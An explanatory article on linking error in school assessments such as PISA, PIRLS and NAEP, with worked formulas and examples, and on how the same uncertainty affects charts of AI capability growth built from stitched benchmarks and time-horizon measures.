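# Linking error and uncertainty in long-run trends of AI capability

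## What is linking error, and why do charts of AI progress have it?

Linking means putting results from different tests on one scale to make them comparable. School assessments depend on it for every trend they report. PISA, the test of 15-year-olds that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs in dozens of countries, replaces some of its questions each round and repeats others, called anchor items, to link one round to the next. Linking error is the uncertainty in the comparison that comes from which anchor items happened to be used, and the OECD publishes a separate figure for it.

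Charts of AI progress involve the same kind of comparison. They put an AI model from 2023 beside one from 2026, though the two may share few tests or none, and people then read growth rates from the trend line. Those growth rates have linking error too, and the testing literature has methods for estimating it.

### Four shared questions

Suppose a country gives a reading test, and five years later gives a new one that keeps four of the old questions. The share of students who answer correctly rises on all four, but by very different amounts.

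| Anchor item | First test | Second test | Gain (points) | Average gain without this item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 52% | 2 | 12.7 |
| B | 40% | 48% | 8 | 10.7 |
| C | 55% | 65% | 10 | 10.0 |
| D | 45% | 65% | 20 | 6.7 |

The average gain is 10 points, but item A alone would have given a gain of 2, and item D alone a gain of 20. Perhaps schools had begun to teach the material in item D, or the passage for item A had become dated. Such a change in an anchor item's difficulty relative to the other items is called item drift. The country could just as reasonably have kept four other questions, which would have given a different average.

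Testing more students does not reduce linking error. Even with a million students in each year, which would give the gain on each item almost exactly, the gain would still be 2 on A and 20 on D. The result depends on the choice of items "even in infinite sample sizes of persons", as Robitzsch (2023) writes in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*. Adding anchor items does reduce the error, because the quirks of single questions partly cancel. In the simplest case, the linking error is the standard deviation of the gains divided by the square root of the number of items. Here, with four items, that is 7.5 divided by 2, or about 3.7 points. With the same spread, sixteen items would reduce it to 1.9 and a hundred would reduce it to 0.75.

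In real assessments, too, links with more common items had smaller errors. Martin, Mullis and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating linking error in PIRLS*, report that PISA's early links in reading and science used 22 to 28 common items and had linking errors of 3.1 to 5.3 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. A mathematics link with 48 common items had an error of 1.4 points. The number of items explains only part of this difference. Going from 28 items to 48 should reduce an error of 3.1 only to about 2.4, so the mathematics items must also have drifted less.

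The usual margins of error have long left this out. Michaelides and Haertel (2004), in *Sampling of Common Items*, studied a statewide assessment and found that the choice of common items added about as much error to the link as the choice of students did, so the conventional standard error reflected only about half of the variation. According to Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, standard errors for a link are still usually calculated as if the items were fixed.

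The spread between anchor items cannot reveal a change that affects all of them equally. If every shared question became harder by the same amount, the change would be mistaken for a fall in ability, and the estimated linking error would be zero. Something partly like this happened in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running US survey. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes an apparent substantial drop in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds, alongside a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Zwick (1992) traces the drop partly to changes in the order and context in which students saw the old questions. A later analysis led to the advice to keep the measure the same when measuring change (Education Week, 1990).

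### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Percentages work badly over long periods. A student who already gets 95% right has little room to show improvement, and no percentage exists for questions that a student never saw. Large assessments therefore use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, on one scale. The simplest member is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960:

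P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A student whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the student's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above.

To link two tests, an analyst can fit this formula to each year's answers separately, setting each group's average ability to zero. If the second group is better, the anchor items will look easier in the second fit, and the average drop in their difficulty is the estimated gain in ability. Differences between items in the size of this drop are item drift, and the spread of the drops gives the linking error, just as the spread of the percentage gains did above.

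The two-parameter version adds a slope for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The steeper an item's slope, the more sharply it separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it.

The data don't determine this scale's origin or unit. If a student has ability 3 and an item has difficulty 1 and slope 1, the slope times the difference is 2, which gives an 88% chance of success. The result is still 2 if we add 100 to both the ability and the difficulty (103 − 101), or if we multiply the original ability and difficulty by ten and divide the slope by ten (0.1 × (30 − 10)). All three scales predict every answer equally well, so whoever builds the scale has to choose an origin and a unit. PIRLS, an international reading test, set the mean of its 2001 results to 500 and the standard deviation to 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain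 and colleagues, 2025), which built a scale of this kind for AI, set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

A reader therefore can't interpret "capability rose by 20 units" without knowing the convention. The ratio between two increases stays the same if the scale is stretched evenly. If capability rose by 2 units one year and 4 the next, then on a scale stretched tenfold it rose by 20 and then 40, and growth doubled on both scales. However, a scale that stretched more towards the top would turn steady growth into accelerating growth. The assumed shape of the curve rules out such a scale, but that shape is also a choice.

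### Telling the errors apart

Linking error adds to two more familiar kinds of error. Sampling error arises because an assessment tests only some students, or because an AI model is run only a limited number of times. Measurement error is the imprecision of each individual result. A student may make a lucky guess or have a bad morning, and an AI model's score may depend on the software the tester wraps around it.

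Which of these errors matters most depends on the question. Michaelides and Haertel found that measurement error was the largest part of the error in one student's score. For the average of a large group, measurement and sampling error shrink as the group grows, but linking error does not, so it may end up the largest. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, as in *Linking Error Estimation in Fixed Item Parameter Calibration* (Robitzsch, 2025). If the 10-point gain above had a sampling error of 3 and a linking error of 3.7, the total error would be about 4.8. Testing four times as many students would reduce it to about 4.0, but no number of students would bring it below 3.7.

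Linking error does not affect some comparisons. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) leaves it out of gender gaps, because an error in placing the whole scale shifts boys' and girls' scores by the same amount.

The jackknife and the bootstrap estimate such errors by repeating the calculation on altered versions of the data, which makes them useful where no simple formula exists. The jackknife leaves out one unit at a time. The last column of the table shows the average gain with each of the four anchor items left out in turn, and the standard jackknife formula turns those four averages into an error of 3.7 points, the same as before. The bootstrap redraws the data with replacement. One redraw of the four items might be A, C, C and D, with an average gain of 10.5, and another might be A, A, B and B, with an average of 5. After thousands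 of redraws, the standard deviation of the averages is the estimated error. With only four items, this estimate is somewhat low, at about 3.2.

Resampling students estimates sampling error, so an analyst who wants to estimate linking error has to resample the anchor items instead. The resampled units also have to be independent. Questions about the same reading passage tend to drift together, and Robitzsch warns in the 2023 paper that treating them as separate units makes the error estimate too small.

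### The same gap in AI testing

AI developers and researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. No single benchmark covers the whole range of AI capability. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models solve nearly every problem and their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The benchmarks that replace saturated ones are too hard for older systems. GPT-2 was much more capable than GPT, but both of these early OpenAI language models would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

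A stitched index is one capability score built from many benchmarks that different AI models took at different times. An old AI model shares one benchmark with one from in between, which shares another with a new one, and a two-parameter formula places all of them on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible pairings were empty. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a public index of this kind. Because the AI models in such an index also link the benchmarks to one another, linking error can come from which AI models or which benchmarks happen to be included.

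Long trends need several links in a row, and the errors build up. In the Rasch case, if drift in one link is unrelated to drift in the next, the squares of the linking errors add, so two links with an error of 3.7 each give a combined error of 5.2. Testing programmes guard against this with extra links. Moses reports that from 1994 to 2016, the SAT, a US admissions test, tied each new form to four old ones.

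Time-horizon charts have the same gap, though it arises differently. A time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It is measured in hours, which look like a natural unit, whereas a stitched index has none. But the tasks become too easy for newer models, as benchmarks do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, originally used tasks that mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and rapid progress forced it to build longer ones. Successive task suites therefore overlap only in part. Comparing results across them relies on the shared tasks, and on an hour of human work being about as hard for an AI model in the new tasks as in the old.

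### Where the parallel is weak

PISA draws thousands of students at random in each country, but AI models are not a random sample. A handful of companies release a few leading systems a year. Several come from the same developer and share similar data and training methods, so their results may be correlated, much like results on questions about the same passage. A bootstrap over AI models can show how much a trend depends on particular systems, but there is no real population to generalise to, so its interval is less trustworthy than the same interval from a student survey.

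AI benchmarks also differ from school tests. PIRLS uses the same framework for new and old items and keeps its anchor items secret between rounds. AI benchmarks come from unrelated groups and test different skills, and many are public, so their questions can end up in training data and become easier for later AI models. Developers also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Moses uses "equating" only for linking alternate forms of a single test. Links between distinct tests, including those in AI indices, are weaker and may hold only for the group that took the tests.

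### The claims at stake

Decisions may soon depend on such measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal for AI companies to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. An error in the measurement would then move the point at which a company has to stop.

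People use capability charts to support three kinds of claim. The simplest is that one AI model is more capable than another. Ho and colleagues scored the ten best AI models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other, so a small change in the mix of benchmarks could reorder them.

Another claim is that capability grows at a stated rate. The same paper estimates that the leading AI models gain 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). METR's current evidence is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Estimating such a rate requires links that hold across years, though the estimate can average over many AI models.

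The claim that growth has sped up is the hardest to support, because it compares two rates, and drift in the links between the earlier and later periods can look like a change in rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) claims that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval for that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times.

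## How do school assessments calculate linking error?

PISA has calculated linking error in two ways. Until the 2012 round, it measured how much the difficulty of individual questions shifted between rounds. Since 2015, it has measured how much countries' old results change when analysts rescore them with new estimates of question difficulty. The two methods can give very different results, and critics argue that they don't measure the same thing.

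### From item difficulties to PISA points

The OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014) describes the older link in four steps. Analysts estimate the difficulty of every item from the new round's answers. They find the constant that gives the anchor items the same average difficulty as in the previous round. They estimate students' abilities using the new difficulties. Finally, they shift the ability estimates in every country by that constant, so an error in it moves every country's trend by the same amount.

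The linking error is the uncertainty in that constant. An invented example has six reading items, two on each of three passages. Their difficulties are on the Rasch scale, with the average student at zero in each round.

| Item | Passage | Difficulty, first round | Difficulty, second round | Shift | Shift minus average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lighthouse | −0.80 | −0.65 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
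| 2 | Lighthouse | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 3 | Bees | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 4 | Bees | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 5 | Bicycle | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| 6 | Bicycle | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The average shift is −0.10. The items look 0.10 units easier in the second round, so the students have apparently gained 0.10 units of ability. To convert this to PISA points, we need the standard deviation of the students' ability. PISA set its scales so that students in OECD countries had a mean score of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 in a base year. If the standard deviation of ability was 1.25 units in that year, one unit is worth 80 points, and the gain is 8 points.

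The last column shows how unevenly the items shifted. Its squares add up to 0.15. Dividing by five, one less than the number of items, gives a variance of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.173. Then:

linking error = standard deviation of the shifts / √(number of anchor items) = 0.173 / √6 = 0.071

That is 5.7 points, on a gain of 8.

Anyone reusing the formula could be misled by the OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017), which gives the standard deviation for the older method without dividing it by the square root. Martin and colleagues, however, describe PISA's figure as the standard error of a mean, which includes the division. The published numbers also fit this description better. If the 1.4-point error of PISA's mathematics link were the undivided standard deviation, then at 80 points per unit, the share of students answering a typical item correctly would have moved by less than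 half a percentage point in three years relative to the other items, which seems too small.

The formula also assumes, as the OECD acknowledges, that the anchor items are a random sample of all possible link items, though nobody draws them at random. A sceptic could argue that the chosen items define what the test measures, in which case there is no linking error. Robitzsch concedes in the 2023 paper that the population of items is a statistical device, but still recommends reporting linking error almost always, because it shows how much a result depends on items that behave unevenly. This seems right for most uses of PISA, because people who say that reading has improved mean reading in general, not just the particular questions on the test.

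### Questions that share a passage

In the table, both Lighthouse items became harder relative to the rest, perhaps because the passage has become dated. PISA also selects questions by passage, or "unit", rather than individually. The six items are therefore closer to three independent pieces of evidence than six.

Monseur and Berezner raised this objection in 2007, according to the OECD's 2012 report. They also objected that the formula counted every item equally, although an item worth two score points affects a student's result more than an item worth one. PISA responded with a new formula, which it used for the 2006, 2009 and 2012 rounds:

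linking error = √[ Σ mⱼ² (cⱼ − c̄)² / (K (K − 1) m̄²) ]

Here K is the number of passages, mⱼ is the number of score points on passage j, and m̄ is the average number of points per passage. The term cⱼ is the average deviation of the items on passage j, and c̄ is the mean of those averages.

In the example, the passage averages are +0.20 for Lighthouse and −0.10 for each of the other two. All three passages are the same size, so the weights cancel. The squares add up to 0.06, and dividing by 3 × 2 gives 0.01. The linking error is the square root, 0.10, or 8.0 points. It is now as large as the gain, although the students' answers have not changed.

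Robitzsch separates the drift that all questions on a passage share from the drift peculiar to each question. When the passages are of equal size, and the items differ only in difficulty, the result is simple:

linking error² = variance of passage drift / number of passages + variance of item drift / number of items

Suppose both kinds of drift have a standard deviation of 0.1 units, and a link uses 28 questions on seven passages. At 80 points per unit, the linking error is 3.4 points. An analyst who treated the 28 questions as independent would report 2.1 points. Even an unlimited number of questions about the same seven passages would leave an error of 3.0 points, so reducing it further would require more passages.

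### The jackknife over items and passages

These formulas apply to a link that simply averages the shifts. For more complicated links, analysts can use the jackknife. Robitzsch gives this version, citing Monseur and Berezner:

linking error = √[ (I − 1)/I × Σ (gain without item i − gain with all items)² ]

I is the number of items. Without item 1, the gain in the example rises from 8 points to 12. Without item 5, it falls to 4.8. Putting all six results into the formula gives 5.7 points, the same as before.

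To account for items that share a passage, the analyst leaves out a whole passage at a time and counts passages instead of items. The estimated gain is 16 points without Lighthouse, and 4 points without Bees or without Bicycle. This jackknife gives a linking error of 8.0 points, again matching the formula. It also shows where the uncertainty comes from, since leaving out Lighthouse doubles the estimated gain.

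Robitzsch tested the item jackknife on simulated links with 10 to 80 items, running each of 48 set-ups 40,000 times. The jackknife's 95% confidence intervals were about as reliable as those from the best formula. One simpler formula produced intervals that were too narrow when the link had ten items.

That simulation assumed that the analyst knew every item's difficulty exactly. In practice the difficulties are estimated from a sample of students, so the estimated shifts would differ a little even if no item had drifted. The jackknife estimate includes this noise along with any real drift. Robitzsch's 2025 paper therefore warns that the usual jackknife estimates are too high, and proposes a correction.

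The size of the correction depends on the number of test-takers. In the example, the variance of the shifts is 0.03. If sampling alone gives each shift a standard error of 0.05 units, subtracting its square, 0.0025, lowers the linking error only from 5.7 to 5.4 points. With a standard error of 0.15, the linking error would fall to 2.8 points, because about three quarters of the apparent variance would be noise. PISA could mostly ignore the correction when it pooled 500 students from each of dozens of countries to estimate its item difficulties, but the correction would matter for a test with a few dozen takers.

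### The PIRLS estimate

Martin and colleagues took another approach for PIRLS. The 2001 test had 98 items on eight passages. The 2006 test kept 49 of those items and added 76 new ones. To link the tests, analysts used both years' answers to estimate the properties of all the items together. Every 2001 item then had two sets of estimates, the original and the new.

The researchers scored the 2001 students twice, once with each set of item estimates. The students' answers were the same both times, so the researchers attributed the difference between the scores to the change in the estimates. PIRLS represents each student's ability by five "plausible values", which are random draws from the range of abilities that fit the student's answers and background. The researchers compared the two scorings for each draw, averaged the differences, and used a jackknife to find the standard error of each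 country's average difference. They used this standard error as the country's linking error.

Across 26 countries and two Canadian provinces, most averages moved by less than half a point. The linking errors ranged from 0.6 points in Singapore to 2.0 in Latvia, with an international average of 1.1. Including them changed the statistical significance of the trend in only one country, Lithuania.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the jackknife was applied to differences between students' scores and never left out an item. It therefore can't show what would have happened if PIRLS had kept four other passages. A country that tested more students would generally get a smaller reported linking error, even with the same common items. The figures also describe how precisely the researchers measured the movement in a country's average, not how large the movement was. Morocco's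 2001 average fell by 3.3 points under the new estimates, but its linking error was only 1.5.

Martin and colleagues compared their average of 1.1 points with PISA's 1.4 for a similar number of common items, and concluded that reliable trends depend mainly on having many common items. That advice is sound, but the similarity of the two numbers is weak evidence for it because they measure different things.

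### PISA's method since 2015

In 2015, most countries taking PISA moved from paper to computers, and a new contractor rescaled the earlier rounds with a more flexible statistical model. Many items didn't fit well under the Rasch model, which gives every item the same slope. In the rescaled data, only 77 of 179 mathematics items, 42 of 223 reading items and 19 of 133 science items kept the common slope. Some items also got their own difficulty or slope in particular countries.

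The OECD gave two main reasons for dropping the old linking error. It used only difficulties, so it did not suit items with different slopes, and it took no account of items that behave differently from country to country. The replacement also rescores old answers, as PIRLS does, but it measures how far the countries' results move. For a comparison between 2012 and 2015, the steps are:

1. Take each country's 2012 average under the original item estimates, which used only the data from that round.
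2. Estimate the items again from a larger set of data that includes 2015, and rescore the 2012 students with the new estimates.
3. Put the new scores on the old scale by matching the overall mean and spread. Then subtract each country's new 2012 average from its original one. Across countries, these differences should average out to zero.
4. Take the spread of the differences as the linking error.

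For the last step, PISA uses a robust measure of spread called Sₙ:

Sₙ = 1.1926 × medianᵢ ( medianⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| )

For each country, the calculation finds the median distance between its difference and those of all the countries, then takes the median of those medians. A constant scales the result to match the standard deviation when the differences follow a bell curve. The OECD chose a robust measure because the data are sparse, with only one observation from each country that has results in both rounds.

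Suppose five countries' averages change by −4, −3, −2, −1 and +10 points. The standard deviation of these changes is 5.1, but Sₙ is only 2.4 because one large change has little effect on a median. This keeps one outlying country from inflating the error for every country. But PISA publishes one linking error per subject and pair of rounds, so the country whose average rose by 10 points is given the same error of 2.4 as the others.

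PISA has kept this method. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) gives the same definitions and again uses Sₙ.

### Do the old and new figures measure the same thing?

In *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024) compared the two methods and concluded that the new linking error "reflects different aspects of uncertainties and model error" rather than generalising the old one. Model error arises when the statistical model doesn't describe the answers correctly. Robitzsch had similarly argued in 2023 that the new linking error does not capture the variability that comes from items drifting unevenly.

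Suppose, as an extreme case, that the six items in the table drift in exactly the same way in every country. The old method gives a linking error of 5.7 points, or 8.0 if it allows for shared passages. Under the new method, analysts rescore the first round with altered difficulties. Every country took the same items, so all the averages move by nearly the same amount, and step 3 removes any movement the countries share. The new linking error is therefore close to zero. But the trend still depends heavily on the Lighthouse passage, since dropping it would double the gain.

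Suppose that no item drifts, but analysts switch from the Rasch model to one whose slopes differ between items. Countries that do well on the steeper items move up and others move down. The new linking error is positive, while the old one would be zero.

The OECD's 2015 report calls the new figure "analogous" to the old one. It also lists the choice of trend items as a source of uncertainty and describes them as one of an infinite number of possible sets, but the procedure does not vary that choice. The OECD's 2022 report repeats the 2015 reasoning without discussing the criticism. Robitzsch's paper had appeared in January 2023, but his fuller comparison, written with Lüdtke, did not appear in a journal issue until February 2024. The OECD could naturally reply next in the technical report for PISA 2025, which its *Reader's guide* to that round's results lists as forthcoming.

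The OECD does have a point about the old formula, which left out differences between countries. Imagine that one country's curriculum makes its students unusually good at certain items. If both tests contain those items, the advantage cancels out of the trend. If the second test replaces some of them, the country's score can fall although its students are as able as before. Robitzsch includes this effect in a formula for the trend of a single country. In the Rasch case, it adds the following to the squared linking error:

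τ² × ( 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ − 2N₀/(N₁N₂) )

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of items in the two tests, N₀ is the number they share, and τ is the standard deviation of the country's stable advantages and disadvantages on single items. If the tests share all their items, the expression is zero. If each test has 50 items, 25 of them shared, and τ is 0.3 units, this effect alone contributes an error of 3.4 points. Like the drift of the anchor items, this error comes from the choice of items.

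So the new figure helps judge how much a country's past result depends on how analysts scaled it. The formula for clustered items or a jackknife over passages is better for judging whether another set of anchor items would have given a different trend. A small value of the new figure is not evidence that the older kind of error is small.

### When items also differ in slope

According to the OECD's technical report on PISA 2015, the old approach was possible only for the Rasch model. Robitzsch later derived a formula for the two-parameter model, where linking has to determine the unit of the scale as well as its origin. The analyst finds the unit from the average change in the logarithm of the items' slopes, converts the difficulties to that unit, and then averages their shifts to find the gain, as before.

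If slopes drift, the estimated unit is slightly wrong, which adds a further error to the second group's average ability:

linking error = √{ [ τ_b² + (μ − b̄)² τ_a² − 2(μ − b̄) τ_ab ] / I }

In this formula, μ is the second group's average ability, b̄ is the average difficulty of the anchor items, and I is the number of anchor items. τ_b is the standard deviation of the drift in difficulty, τ_a is the standard deviation of the drift in log slope, and τ_ab is the covariance of the two drifts. If slopes don't drift, every term after τ_b² is zero and the formula reduces to the older one.

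The linking error now also depends on how far the group's ability is from the items' difficulty. If a scale's unit is slightly off, the error grows with distance, as it does with a mismarked ruler. With 20 items, both standard deviations at 0.25, and a correlation of 0.3 between the two kinds of drift, the linking error is 0.056 units for a group whose ability equals the items' average difficulty. It is 0.066 for a group one unit above that difficulty and 0.090 for a group one unit below. Anchor items that are much too easy or too hard for one of the groups therefore make a poor link, even if there are many of them. This will matter for AI benchmarks, because the best systems often end up far above the difficulty of older tests.

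Weighting items unequally can also increase the error. When analysts estimate several rounds jointly, as PISA did in 2015 with data going back to 2006, items that nearly everyone gets right or wrong have less influence. Robitzsch shows that, if only difficulties drift, the linking error is then at least the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. If ten of 20 items had full weight and the other ten had a quarter of it, the link would be about as precise as one with 15 equally weighted items.

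### Combining linking error with sampling error

The OECD's 2012 report calculates the total error for Norway, whose average mathematics score rose from 495 in 2003 to 498 in 2009. The sampling errors of the two averages were 2.38 and 2.40 points, and the linking error was 1.99. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.92 points, so the 3-point rise is within the error.

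If the linking error still contains noise from the sampling of students, this sum counts that noise twice, which is why Robitzsch's 2025 paper corrects the total error as well. *Estimation of standard error, linking error and total error* (Robitzsch, 2024) treats the three errors together in the two-parameter model. It also covers robust links, which limit the influence of a few items that drift badly.

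Testing whether a trend has sped up or slowed down is harder because it involves three rounds. The analyst subtracts the earlier change from the later one. If the middle round's average is too high, the earlier change looks too large and the later one too small. The result is off by twice the error in that average, so the middle round's squared sampling error is multiplied by four. The errors of the two links can also be correlated, because many of the same items appear in all three rounds. The 2012 report gives a formula for this covariance.

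Greece's mathematics average was 445 in 2003, 459 in 2006 and 466 in 2009. The country gained 14 points and then 7, so its progress appears to have halved. The standard error of the difference between those gains, including linking error, is 8.3 points, compared with about 5.1 for the first gain alone. The 14-point gain is statistically significant, but the 7-point slowdown is smaller than its standard error. Most of that standard error comes from sampling, and leaving out linking error would reduce it only to 8.1.

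## How is linking error reported, and does it change conclusions about schools?

PISA adds its published linking error to the uncertainty of every country's score change. This error is often large enough to determine whether the change is statistically significant. The US national assessment adds a linking error mainly for comparisons between paper and digital tests.

### PISA's rule for a change between two years

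The OECD gives this rule in its annex on comparing PISA rounds:

standard error of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + LE²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the country's two averages, and LE is the linking error.

Suppose a country's reading average rises by 8 points between 2015 and 2018, with a standard error of 2.5 points in each year. Without linking error, the standard error of the change is 3.5 points. A change usually counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, which here is 6.9 points, so the gain is significant. But the published linking error for reading between those rounds is 3.93 points. Including it raises the standard error to 5.3 points and the threshold to 10.4, so the gain is no longer significant.

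Even a country that tested every 15-year-old would need a gain of 7.7 points. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students of about this age gain around 20 points in a year, so 7.7 points is roughly 40% of a year's learning.

The published linking errors for comparisons with PISA 2018 are:

| Earlier round | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.04 | – | – |
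| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | – |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

Linking error doesn't always grow with the time between rounds. For reading in 2018, it is smaller in the comparison with 2000 than in the one with 2003, because each estimate directly compares an old round's original scores with its rescored ones instead of adding up errors along a chain of rounds. A round can therefore have a larger error than an older one if analysts originally scaled it in an unusual way or with few questions.

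PISA tests one main subject in depth each round and the other two with fewer questions. The main subject was reading in 2000, 2009 and 2018, and mathematics in 2003. The OECD's technical report on PISA 2022 lists this rotation among the influences on linking error, along with changes in the test's content, format and scaling. The rotation may explain why the linking error for mathematics is smaller for 2003 than for 2006 or 2009.

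### Percentages and longer trends

The rule above works for averages, but for the share of students below a proficiency level, the OECD uses simulation. It draws 500 possible errors from a bell curve whose standard deviation is the linking error for average scores, adds each one to the students' scores, and recounts the share. The standard deviation of the 500 results is the linking error for that share.

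The effect of linking error on the share of students below a cut-off depends on how many students score near that cut-off. In a hypothetical country where scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, a linking error of 3.93 points would change the share of students below 400 by about 1 percentage point. If the average were 420 instead, more students would score close to 400, and the same error would change the share by about 1.5 percentage points.

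For trends over several rounds, the OECD fits a straight line through all of a country's results. Using every round makes the slope less sensitive to one abnormal result than a comparison of two years would be. The OECD estimates the slope's linking error by simulating 2,000 cases in which the true trend is zero and only the linking errors vary, allowing for correlations between the errors of different links. It also fits curves, which can indicate that progress has sped up or slowed down. It does this only for countries with at least five comparable rounds, because a curve fitted to fewer could too easily follow the noise.

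### Which recent results depend on it?

The large falls in recent PISA results are probably too big to be explained by linking error. OECD's *Changes in performance and equity in education between 2018 and 2022* reports that the average across 35 OECD countries fell by almost 15 points in mathematics and by 10 in reading. By 2025, mathematics had fallen by another 9 points and reading by another 14. Even the smallest of these falls, 9 points, is significant unless its standard error is above 4.6 points. The largest linking error between 2015 and 2018, the last pair of consecutive rounds in the table, was 3.93 points, and sampling adds very little to the error of an average over so many countries.

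In science, by contrast, the average fell by 3 points between 2022 and 2025, which the OECD describes as no significant change. If each country's average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, the standard error is only 0.4 points for the average of 35 countries and 0.6 for the change in that average between two rounds. With sampling error alone, a 3-point fall would be five times its standard error, so linking error is the likely reason it isn't significant. A linking error of 1.5 points, the published value for science between 2015 and 2018, would be enough to explain this.

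The gap between high and low achievers in science also widened by about 3 points, and the OECD does treat this as a real change. The gap is the difference between the score that 90% of students fall below and the score that 10% fall below. As with gender gaps, its standard error includes no linking error, because shifting the whole scale doesn't change the gap.

PISA's published errors may also be too small. In 2019, Robitzsch and Lüdtke recalculated the standard errors for reading trends between 2006 and 2009 with a method that accounted more fully for the choice of items, and the number of countries with a significant change fell from 13 to 5. They examined the linking error PISA used at the time, but the newer figure accounts even less for the choice of anchor items.

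### When does the error cancel?

An error that shifts the whole scale matters when judging whether a country improved, but not when judging whether it improved more than another country.

Suppose that country A gains 8 points in reading between 2015 and 2018 while country B loses 4, and all four averages have a standard error of 2.5 points. With the published linking error of 3.93 points, neither change is statistically significant. If the linking error shifts both countries' scores by the same amount, it cancels out of the 12-point difference between the two changes, which then has a standard error of 5.0 points. We could be fairly confident that A did better than B relative to 2015 without knowing whether A improved or B declined.

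Because the countries share the linking error, their changes are also not independent evidence. Between 2022 and 2025, the average science score fell in 41 of the 74 countries and economies with comparable results in all three subjects. The true number would be 29 if the whole 2025 scale were 3 points too low, and 49 if it were 3 points too high. These counts use the published changes, which the OECD rounds to whole points, and include changes too small to be statistically significant.

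Until 2012, PISA's linking error was shared by all countries. The newer figure reflects how far countries move relative to one another, so this error does not cancel when we compare two countries.

In the example, if A and B had independent linking errors of 3.93 points, the standard error of the difference would be 7.5 and the 12-point difference would not be significant. Leaving linking error out of gender gaps is reasonable for either kind of error, as long as the error affects boys and girls equally. For comparisons between countries, it would be safer to include the newer figure.

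Comparisons of AI models raise the same issue. If two models take the same benchmarks, an error in linking their scores to earlier years affects both equally, but a change in the mix of benchmarks could still favour one developer's models over another's.

### PIRLS and NAEP

The original PIRLS comparison of 2001 and 2006 did not include linking error. Martin and colleagues later added an estimate of it, which made little difference, but they did not vary the choice of passages in that estimate.

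NAEP, the US survey that had the reading anomaly in 1986, treats linking error differently. In ordinary years, its analysts fit the current and previous assessments together, using the common items as the link, according to NCES, the US education statistics agency responsible for NAEP. The standard error of a paper-based result covers sampling and measurement error but has no separate term for the choice of common items.

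NCES includes linking error in its variance estimates when it compares results from paper tests with results from digital ones. *NAEP Variance Estimation During Transition to Digitally Based Assessment* applies this to mathematics and reading in grades 4 and 8, for comparisons of results from 2017 onwards with those from 2015 and earlier. Two digital results depend on the same link, so most of its error should cancel when they are compared with each other.

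To estimate the effect of the switch, NAEP ran bridge studies, which give the old and new versions of a test to two random samples from the same population. The two groups should be equally able, so apart from chance, any difference between their results comes from the change of format. Bailey (2021), in *NAEP DBA-PBA Linking Error With EdSurvey*, describes how analysts then convert digital results to the paper scale:

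paper-scale score = b + a × digital ability

They choose a and b so that the digital group has the same mean and standard deviation as the paper group. Suppose the paper group averages 250 points with a standard deviation of 36, while the digital group averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Then a is 36/0.9, or 40, and b is 250 − 40 × 0.1, or 246. A student in the digital group with an ability of 1.0 gets a score of 40 × 1.0 + 246, or 286.

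The linking error here comes from which students happened to be in the two samples. If each sample's average has a standard error of 1 point, the linking error is about 1.4 points for a group at the national average. It is larger for groups far from the average, because an error in the slope, a, matters more there. With simple random samples and bell-shaped scores, it would be 1.7 points for a group one standard deviation from the average and 2.4 points for a group two standard deviations away. The NCES also lets the error vary with the score, using a quadratic formula whose coefficients come from simulation.

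In some subjects, the agency reported results from the paper and digital samples combined, so the students used to estimate the link also counted towards the scores. For the 2018 tests in civics, geography and US history, it recalculated the link 62 times with different student weights and 100 times with different pairs of plausible values. The sampling and measurement errors therefore already included the uncertainty in the link, and no separate term was needed.

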